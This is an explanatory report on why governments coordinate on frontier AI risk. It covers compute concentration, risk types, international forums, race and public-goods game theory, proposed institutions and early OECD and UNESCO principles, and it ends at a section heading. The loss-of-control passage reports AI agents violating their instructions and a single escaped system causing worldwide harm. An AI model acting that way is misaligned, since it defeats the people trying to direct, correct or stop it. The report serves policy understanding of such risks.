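# Why governments seek multilateral coordination on frontier AI risk

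## What frontier AI is and what governments can agree on

Multilateral coordination on frontier AI means joint action by three or more governments on the most capable general-purpose AI models. It ranges from shared statements to binding treaties. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, but people in every country may use them or be harmed by them. Other governments therefore want a say in how companies build and release the models.

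### The frontier and who builds it

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer, while a narrow AI system does one job, such as reading X-rays. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Before the summit, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced" ones, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The summit's joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), also refers to "highly capable general-purpose AI models" and places particular safety risks at the frontier.

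Because the definition is relative, the models it covers change over time. A model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now, so any rule about frontier AI needs a way to decide repeatedly which models it covers. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States does this partly through a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", set up by Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Other governments may therefore not be able to see which models qualify.

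Most countries do not need frontier AI for everyday uses. They can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones, as a UN panel pointed out in a November 2026 brief covered by Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). But new capabilities and the dangers that come with them tend to appear at the frontier first.

The best-known figures on who builds frontier AI come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. The panel examined the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, the clusters of specialised chips on which developers train and run their models. In 2025, about 75% of the computing power in those clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was in all other countries combined. American institutions produced 59 notable models that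 year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of notable models, so government promises about frontier AI are mostly promises to ask or require something of companies.

The computing shares are estimates from an incomplete sample. The panel took them from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), and the research group Epoch AI dates them to May 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that, according to Epoch's documentation, Epoch's cluster data cover only 10 to 20% of the world total. If Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, the sample understates China's share.

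Other evidence still points to a wide American lead. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count of chips by owner. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

A few other places also have leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The UN panel names the European firm ASML as the dominant supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

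### Three kinds of risk

Governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific report on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to advise on the text.

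Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using a model to do harm, for instance by running scams, breaking into computers or seeking help with a biological weapon. Cyberattacks cross borders most easily, because computers all over the world run the same software. The UN panel describes a frontier model that turned publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. A gang in one country could use a model from a second country to shut down a hospital in a third, whose government would have had no say over the model's safeguards.

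Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended, and some come from mundane errors. The panel cites a Tigrinya machine translation that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and a clinic there depends on developers who probably work on another continent and may never hear of the error.

The gravest malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot reliably stop or correct. An AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts with little supervision, can reach computers in any country with an internet connection, so a company's failure to stop its agent can affect other countries. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By July 2026, the UN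 panel was reporting a growing number of cases in which agents violated their instructions, and wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking.

Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI, even if every model works as its developer intended. Bengio and colleagues discuss job losses and people becoming less able to make their own decisions. Such effects could cross borders through tax. If firms in one country replace clerks with an AI service from abroad, their government loses tax on the clerks' wages and the profit is recorded abroad. There is little evidence that this is happening on a large scale. The panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. If national institutions explain that difference, the argument for a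 common international rule is weaker here than for cyberattacks.

Choosing which risks to list is partly political. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from the 2026 edition to focus on frontier risks, while the UN panel gives human rights and culture their own chapters. A government that mainly fears discrimination will not find its concern in a text about loss of control, and vice versa.

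### From sharing information to a body with powers

Governments can respond to these risks together in ways that bind them a little or a lot. From weakest to strongest, the main forms are:

1. Information-sharing. Governments pass each other incident reports, research or test results, and each decides alone what to do with them. The G7 discussed sharing reports of AI incidents at its June 2026 summit in Évian, France.
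2. A declaration. States endorse a political statement without taking on any legal obligation. The Bletchley Declaration is one. A state that ignores it risks embarrassment and little else.
3. Joint testing. AI safety or security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, run tests together and compare methods. Their international network held an exercise on AI agents in July 2025 that looked at leaks of sensitive information and at cybersecurity. Testing of this kind depends on access, which companies in most countries can still refuse.
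4. Common standards. Governments, firms and technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization agree on how to do something, for example how to evaluate a model. A standard binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it. After that, a company may have to meet it to sell its product at all.
5. A treaty. It binds the states that ratify it under international law, and they usually have to adjust their own laws to comply.
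6. An international body with powers. Its staff could demand documents, inspect a developer or impose a penalty even if the developer's home government objected.

No worldwide body of the sixth kind exists for frontier AI. The nearest equivalent is a regional one, the European Commission's AI Office. It can demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, evaluate the models, and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

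This order is rough, because a modest joint test that finds a dangerous flaw before release could do more for safety than a treaty that nobody enforces. An arrangement with a grand name can also be weak. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. That is a much weaker role than one with powers of inspection.

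### Where governments meet

Only the United Nations offers a forum open to every state. All 193 members had a seat at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. This broad membership lets the UN claim to speak for the world in its texts, but a great many governments must accept the wording. The General Assembly limited both the dialogue and the scientific panel to civilian AI, so their work excludes military uses. The dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

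Forums that choose their members can agree faster if they are small, but they leave countries out. The G7 brings together seven rich democracies and the EU. The G20 is wider and includes China, India and Brazil. The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley and moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi has had a different host and emphasis each time. The UN panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development body of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The panel calls the existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests a UN platform as one way to fill the gap. The panel is itself a UN body, so it has an interest in that suggestion, but this doesn't change the count of absent countries.

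The distinction between universal and selective forums is not always clear. For example, Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026.

The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing capacity in the panel's count, so a bilateral agreement between them could cover most frontier development without involving any other state. It could also make a multilateral agreement easier to reach, or leave other governments with rules they had no part in writing.

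### Reading official reasons

Three questions recur in these forums from 2018 onwards: why governments should act together rather than separately, who gets to write the rules, and which values the rules should serve (human rights, safety, development, sovereignty or human control).

In the written consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Few UN members build frontier models, so a ranking that counts each government equally will probably favour access to AI.

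The reasons governments give in public are evidence of their motives. Diplomats bargain over single words, and a government that has called a problem international will find it awkward to argue later that the problem doesn't concern other countries. In the Bletchley text, as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, the United States, China and the EU all agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

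A government's own statements about its motives are evidence, but not proof. A government may want safer models and also want to slow down a rival, attract investment or be included in negotiations, and it will tend to publish whichever motive other governments can accept. Joint texts are weaker evidence than a government's own statements, because states with quite different aims can agree to the same wording.

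Governments' actions are a check on their statements. Signing a text is easy, so a refusal to sign usually reveals more than a signature, especially when the government has signed something similar before. In a recorded vote at the United Nations, each state must publicly vote for or against, or abstain. But many UN texts pass by consensus, which leaves no tally to show which states had doubts.

Funding is stronger evidence of a government's commitment than its statements are. Australia gave its new AI safety institute A$29.9 million over four years, and Canada gave its own C$50 million over five. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a single American supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so the smaller government budgets do not show insincerity, but they do limit how much testing each government can do.

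Domestic law is the most demanding check, because it burdens a government's own companies and voters, but it needs careful reading. At Geneva the EU warned against a race to the bottom, in which states lower their safeguards for fear of falling behind rivals. That same summer it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The delay does not necessarily contradict the warning, because those obligations mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

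In 2023, under Joe Biden, the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed, asks developers to voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access before a release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The order is a weak domestic counterpart to that warning, but because it came from a different administration, it is little evidence of whether American officials meant what they endorsed in 2023.

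## The theoretical case for acting together, and its limits

Researchers had worked out most of the arguments for managing frontier AI risks together before the Bletchley summit. They drew on economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers can also use these tools to identify cases where a state is better off without an agreement.

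### Externalities, arbitrage and the race to the bottom

A government that requires a company to test a model before release imposes most of the expense and delay on its own country. But if criminals later use the model to attack computers in forty countries, most of the victims will live abroad. This is a cross-border externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the country whose decision caused it. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will require less testing than the world as a whole would want, even if it fully understands the danger.

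*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argued that national rules may be ineffective even inside the country that adopts them, because people there can use foreign models and be affected by accidents abroad. It pointed to AI systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals.

Regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to a country with weaker rules, further undermines strict national rules. If one state requires six months of tests, a developer could do its work in a neighbouring state that requires none. The strict state then loses the jobs and taxes but still faces the risk. Frontier training depends on huge data centres, so a developer probably can't leave as easily as an online betting firm could. But it can choose where to build its next data centre, which gives it bargaining power now.

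A race to the bottom can start even if nobody in it wants weak safeguards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argued that "individually rational decisions can be collectively catastrophic" and used the Cold War as its example. Neither superpower wanted the danger both were in, but each saw the other's arsenal as a threat and kept building weapons.

A parliament can stop such a race within its own country by making every firm run the same tests, but no authority can do that to states, a point made in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A race may be easier to prevent than to end because, the paper adds, racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

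### Safety as a global public good

A public good is something that its supplier can't stop anyone from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A global public good has these properties across borders. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. They contrast these with club goods, such as satellite networks, which an owner can close to outsiders, and with common goods, such as ocean fish stocks, which can be used up.

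AI safety fits this definition only partly. A low chance of an AI catastrophe is a global public good, because even a country that contributed nothing to it benefits. A method for making models safer is closer to a club good until somebody publishes it, because a company can keep it secret and a government can restrict its export.

Public goods invite free-riding, in which a state enjoys the benefit of a good but leaves others to provide it. How bad this gets depends on how many states have to contribute. According to a review by Anomaly (2009), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished three cases in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

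Some goods need only a single best effort. One capable state could protect everyone from an asteroid by building a missile system to deflect it. The closest equivalent in AI is knowledge, such as a reliable test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Once one institute publishes the test, the others can use it. Even so, each capable state would rather another state paid. AI safety research also has a problem that asteroid defence mostly lacks. Blomquist and colleagues note that some of this research also makes models more capable, so a state may have a security reason to keep the results to itself.

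Other goods depend on the weakest participant. The world can't eradicate polio while the virus still circulates in one country. Preventing the spread of a dangerous model is similar. If one developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or lets a thief copy them, other developers' precautions can no longer keep that capability out of the wrong hands. The same applies to preventing loss of control, if a single escaped system could do worldwide damage. In such cases, a rich state has a selfish reason to help a poorer one secure its data centres.

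The number of possible weak links is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of them could train a frontier model today. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many others may later have a capability that only a handful of firms have now.

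Other goods fall between these extremes and depend on total effort. Slowing climate change is an example, since Monaco's emissions barely matter but no country can slow it alone. Reducing AI-assisted fraud and routine cyberattacks also depends on total effort, because each country that tightens its controls removes some of the harm and no single failure undoes the rest. Many risks have features of more than one type. Fixing a flaw in widely used software, for instance, requires one good patch and then many people to install it.

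According to a library record of its table of contents, Barrett's book also has chapters on "mutual restraint" and on "coordination and global standards". An agreement not to deploy a dangerous system would be an example of restraint, and states would be tempted to cheat on it. If states instead agreed on a standard, such as a common format for test reports, none would gain by choosing another format once most used it.

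Barrett compared two environmental treaties to show how design affects free-riding. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on states that refused to comply once enough countries had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly accepted the comparison but thought it incomplete, because ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels cost far more. The burden of AI safeguards may vary in the same way, since a few weeks of testing would be a small burden like Montreal's, but giving up a decisive military system would be harder than complying with Kyoto.

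Anomaly also argued that Barrett stretched the idea too far by calling the protection of human rights a global public good on the grounds that people everywhere suffer in sympathy with the victims. If the harm lay in knowing about a massacre, Anomaly replied, governments could supply the good by covering it up. People also disagree about which practices violate rights. A government can defend AI safety as a public good by appealing to every state's self-interest, but for human rights it needs a moral or legal argument, which a state with other values may reject.

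### A worked example

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that five equal states face a possible AI catastrophe that would cause 1,000 units of harm, or 200 for each state. A safeguard costs a state 4 units and cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 to the world but only 2 to each of the five states. A state that acts alone gives up 4, gains 2 and ends up with −2. If all five act, the risk falls by five points, so each state gains 10, gives up 4 and ends up with 6. A state that free-rides on the other four gains 8 and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, each state is 2 better off if it does not act. All five therefore stay out and get 0, although each could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

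Now suppose a weakest-link case, in which the risk falls by five points if all five states act and does not fall otherwise. Joint action still yields 6 each, while free-riding on the other four yields 0, so no state wants to cheat. But a state that acts while another stays out loses 4. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the others will. A state should act only if it thinks the chance that all four others will act is above 40%. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to believe that each is roughly 80% likely to act.

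In the final case, the safeguards again work separately, but the harm is 200 instead of 1,000, so each state bears 40. Joint action reduces each state's expected loss by 2 but costs it 4, leaving it worse off by 2. A rational state would therefore prefer no agreement, even to one that every other state would keep.

| Case | Acts alone | All five act | Free-rides on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
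| Each safeguard cuts the risk; harm 1,000 | −2 | 6 | 8 |
| Risk falls only if all act; harm 1,000 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Each safeguard cuts the risk; harm 200 | −3.6 | −2 | 1.6 |

With separate safeguards at this price, an agreement is worth having only if the harm is above 400, and above 2,000 each state would adopt the safeguard without one. Two governments can therefore disagree about whether to negotiate simply because they disagree about the size of the harm. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, thinks agreement on AI governance is now in every country's rational interest. In the example, this would be true if the harm were 1,000 but not if it were 200.

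Real states are also unequal. If one of the five bore 600 of the 1,000 units, the safeguard would be worth 6 units to it and it would act alone. Blomquist and colleagues call an actor a "privileged group" if it has enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others contribute. The United States might be one, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also set off more racing, which would cancel some of the benefit.

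The example assumes that everyone knows how much action is enough, but nobody knows this for AI. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) identified conditions in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe they all want to avoid. *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2012), an earlier account of Barrett's climate research, describes one way this happens. When scientists don't know exactly where the threshold for catastrophe lies, countries have an incentive to pledge less than even a weak collective target requires, and then to do less than they pledged.

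Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reports that laboratory games produced the same result. Contributions collapsed when players were unsure of the threshold, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Mengesha thinks frontier AI faces the same problem, since developers disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and can't see how others would respond to it. The games concerned climate change, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The comparison suggests that shared scientific assessments could help states cooperate, provided they reduce the uncertainty rather than just describe it.

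### Models of a race

Unlike the five states in the example, competitors in a race model gain by beating one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

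A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it does, its AI is now riskier by ε. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because when μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

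They solved two other versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone's capability is public. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone's is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

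More information generally raises the danger in this model because teams that know they are close to their rivals cut safety to get ahead. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, full publicity can be safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which are forms of coordination. They also noted that secrecy about capabilities might reduce the danger in some races but makes the trust needed for an agreement harder to build.

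The percentages mean little by themselves because they depend on a made-up μ and on the assumption that the best team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. In their two-state model, the state that is behind can win by luck, and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead improves the odds. They found that public information leads states to compete less when they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. The calming effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high.

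If rival laboratories keep overtaking each other, a small lead today probably decides little, which weakens the case for secrecy, and openness about capabilities should help. A race to build AI that can rapidly improve itself might be much more decisive. Governments can't use the theoretical models to determine which kind of race they are in.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) added time to the model. Two states learn about a risky technology in steps, and in each period they choose whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy it safely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 in a disaster. Because *e* is below 1, each state would rather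 lose the race than suffer the disaster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that a close race is the most dangerous kind when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then waits until it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning, it gambles while still behind. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a trailing runner who can win only by cutting a corner. When such a laggard catches up, the shared risk falls.

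Safety research could also make a disaster more likely. In one numerical example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version of the technology if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. If the chance is above about 20%, they hold back and the overall risk is much lower. Research that cut the danger of each deployment from 21% to 16% could therefore lead states to deploy a technology they had been avoiding. In a very hostile race, they may be deploying it anyway, and then the research does reduce the risk.

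The spread of information can also increase the risk in this model. If leaks or cyber-espionage spread the leader's knowledge, a hopeless laggard may become capable enough to gamble, although a capable one may catch up and take fewer risks. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help one side or the other. They suggest that lowering enmity may work better, since higher enmity never reduces the risk in their model.

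They got similar results for private risks, where a disaster harms only the state that deploys the technology. Their example is the American military's rapid introduction of new aircraft in the Second World War, when aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people on American soil. Competition can thus push a state to accept dangers to its own people, even when the risk doesn't extend to other countries.

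A recent experiment offers some support for the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and responded to what their opponent had just done. The players were individuals, whereas governments have intelligence services, elections and years to think, so the finding is only weak evidence of what states would do.

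### Is AI rivalry a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people describe the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) wrote that states without an authority above them may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all, and that in a game played only once this prevents them from achieving the collective good. If they are right to describe the rivalry this way, promises of restraint are worthless unless somebody can punish cheating.

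The case for acting together depends on what a government would do if it were sure that its rival would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race ahead and win, but in an assurance game it would hold back too. Stafford and colleagues found both patterns in their calculations. When the incentive to cut corners was in a middle range, the states faced an assurance problem even though they were rivals, and refrained from the riskier deployments "if and only if they expect the other player to do so."

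Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends mainly on what winning would be worth. If the first state to build a very powerful AI can control it and use it to dominate others, a state has a reason to race even when its rival holds back. If a rushed system is likely to escape control, the winner shares in the disaster and has much less reason to race. People who take loss of control seriously therefore tend to have better grounds than sceptics for seeing an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

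States that expect to meet again can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by answering cheating with cheating. The tendency of players in the 2026 experiment to respond to an opponent's last move is therefore consistent with either game. But the threat of later punishment no longer deters cheating if one side expects a victory so complete that there will be no later rounds.

Some advocates of racing reject both descriptions because they see no joint gain from restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out their argument in order to dispute it. On this view, military superiority keeps the peace because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. Safety rules that slow the leader would therefore make it less secure. Like the states facing a harm of 200, a government that believes this prefers no agreement even if everyone would comply. The argument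 is weakest for accidents and theft, because a lead over China does not protect Americans from an American model that fails or that a criminal steals.

Motives other than security can also change what states gain from coordinating. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on the role of prestige in the US-Soviet space race. A government that wants to be first for its own sake gains little from developing AI safely at the same pace as its rivals. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) had already treated states' perceptions of benefit and harm as central to whether they coordinate.

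Probably no single game describes the whole rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Neither gains if AI helps a terrorist group build a biological weapon, so cooperation against that risk needs mostly reassurance. But both are tempted to cheat on limits to AI systems that can disable an enemy's air defences. The first case is an assurance problem and should be handled with inspections and shared test results, while the second is a prisoner's dilemma and should be handled with penalties. A government that thinks the harm is small is likely to change its mind only if it sees new evidence.

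Some deals may also need no enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Each side complies because it is better off inside the pact. But when the rewards of being first are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

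### Early proposals for international institutions

Before the Bletchley summit, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had turned these arguments into four possible organisations, each with older models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. It would have little research to draw on, and governments might politicise its work.
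- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is one model. Standards might lag behind the technology, and states might need a reason to join.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. The same systems might have dangerous uses, and many countries lack the infrastructure to use them.
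- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together as the physics laboratory CERN does. It might fail to get access to companies' models, or draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

These bodies address different problems. A joint research project supplies knowledge, and one good effort can be enough. A commission could narrow the disagreement about how large the harm is. Only the governance organisation deals directly with weak links and cheating, and it would need the most power over its members. The proposal itself described adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides as highly difficult.

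A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) offered an answer to the problem of incentives. An International AI Agency would check that national regulators were doing their job. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without certified rules could not import the most advanced AI chips, a restriction that resembles the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol. Belfield thought the agreement feasible because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

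The plan depends on chips remaining the main bottleneck. Belfield acknowledged that big improvements in algorithms, or in training a model across scattered sites, would make it much less compelling. He also proposed that the United States and its allies build frontier models in a joint project and leave agreements with adversaries until the last phase. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging allied teams would usually lower the risk by leaving fewer racers. But if China saw the project as an attempt to shut it out, enmity would rise and push the risk back up.

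### What coordination costs

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues give four reasons for coordinating across borders: externalities, regulatory arbitrage, differences in countries' capacity to govern AI, and potentially incompatible national standards. Because capacity differs, a model may be well supervised in one country and barely at all in another. Incompatible standards split markets and can make safety measures less effective. They also write that countries may trade safety for speed, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable measures.

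An international agreement limits national sovereignty, because a government that has promised to follow a common rule can no longer change it alone when its voters want something else. A treaty or an inspectorate limits sovereignty most, and a declaration hardly limits it at all. Several governments have cited sovereignty as a reason to refuse global rules.

Common rules also leave less room for experimentation. If one country licenses models, a second relies on lawsuits and a third requires only transparency, the rest of the world can compare the results. A single rule ends the comparison early, and a mistake in it affects everyone. This is a serious objection for AI, because researchers know little about which safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues give the example of national rules that identify risky models by the computing power used in training, although developers can now improve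 a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A government can correct an outdated threshold in its own law faster than a hundred governments can amend a treaty. Common rules may also be a poor fit for some countries' economies, cultures and institutions.

Negotiation is also slow. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws typically take years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. States with different values and priorities will usually take longer to agree than one parliament does. Meanwhile, they may delay national measures to keep something to bargain with, or because they expect a better international rule.

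Governments can reduce these costs by agreeing on less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, so long as states close the gaps created by cross-border development and use. They might agree on which tests a model must pass and let each country decide how to enforce them. This leaves some room to experiment, but it works badly against a weakest-link risk if one country enforces nothing.

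In the worked example, when the harm is 1,000, each state gains 6 from joint action. A state that expects to lose more than 6 through delay, lost flexibility and rules that suit it badly is better off staying out, even though the danger is real and the other four would keep their word.

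## Human rights and democratic values as the first common ground, 2018 to 2022

Governments made their first agreements on AI by giving up almost nothing. Between 2019 and 2021 they adopted two sets of principles and founded a research partnership, none of them legally binding. They justified all three by appeal to human rights, and two by appeal to democratic values as well. Officials at the time worried mostly about surveillance, discrimination, privacy and jobs, and the agreements contain very little about catastrophes or loss of control.

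### Three agreements without legal force

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. The Recommendation has five principles: inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. Under the second, those who build or run AI "should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The preamble also gives commercial reasons, such as preserving incentives to innovate and making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

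Forty-two countries approved the OECD's AI principles, according to *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), an account for the US Commerce Department, and there are now 47 adherents. OECD recommendations are political commitments, and the OECD expects adherents to "do their best to implement them". An OECD committee reports periodically on how governments apply the principles, but governments that ignore them face no penalty.

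Frontier risk was far from the agenda in 2019. The OECD safety principle adopted that year called for systems not to "pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use or foreseeable misuse. Adherents did not add until 2024 that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that might cause undue harm.

In 2018, Canada and France announced the International Panel on AI, which they wanted to model on the UN's climate science panel. By January 2020 it had become the Global Partnership on AI (Simonite, 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*). Its founders were the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2020), they promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values", but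 the statement did not require them to change their laws. Their experts would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, reached far more states. In November 2021 its 193 members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by acclamation, without a recorded vote. The members included China but not the United States, which had withdrawn in 2017, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The United States returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

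UNESCO (2021) went further than the OECD in one respect. Its members agreed that AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" and that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to machines. But members apply these provisions "on a voluntary basis" and monitor themselves. UNESCO offers methods for assessing a country's readiness and a system's ethical impact. The Inter Press Service pointed out at the time that some members were known to use AI for mass surveillance, often of minorities and dissidents, so their support for the text is weak evidence that they meant to stop.

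Democracy became less prominent as membership widened. The OECD and the Global Partnership listed democratic values alongside human rights. UNESCO's four headline values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies, and its text mentions democracy only in passing. Nearly every government can endorse human rights in general terms, because each can interpret them differently. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in September 2026, and more than 60 ministers and other representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026).

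Voluntary texts can still have practical effects. The OECD says the EU, the United States, the UN and the Council of Europe use its definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe wrote a binding convention on AI and human rights in 2024, and the G7 built on the OECD principles in its 2023 Hiroshima Process for advanced AI.

### Why the United States joined the Global Partnership

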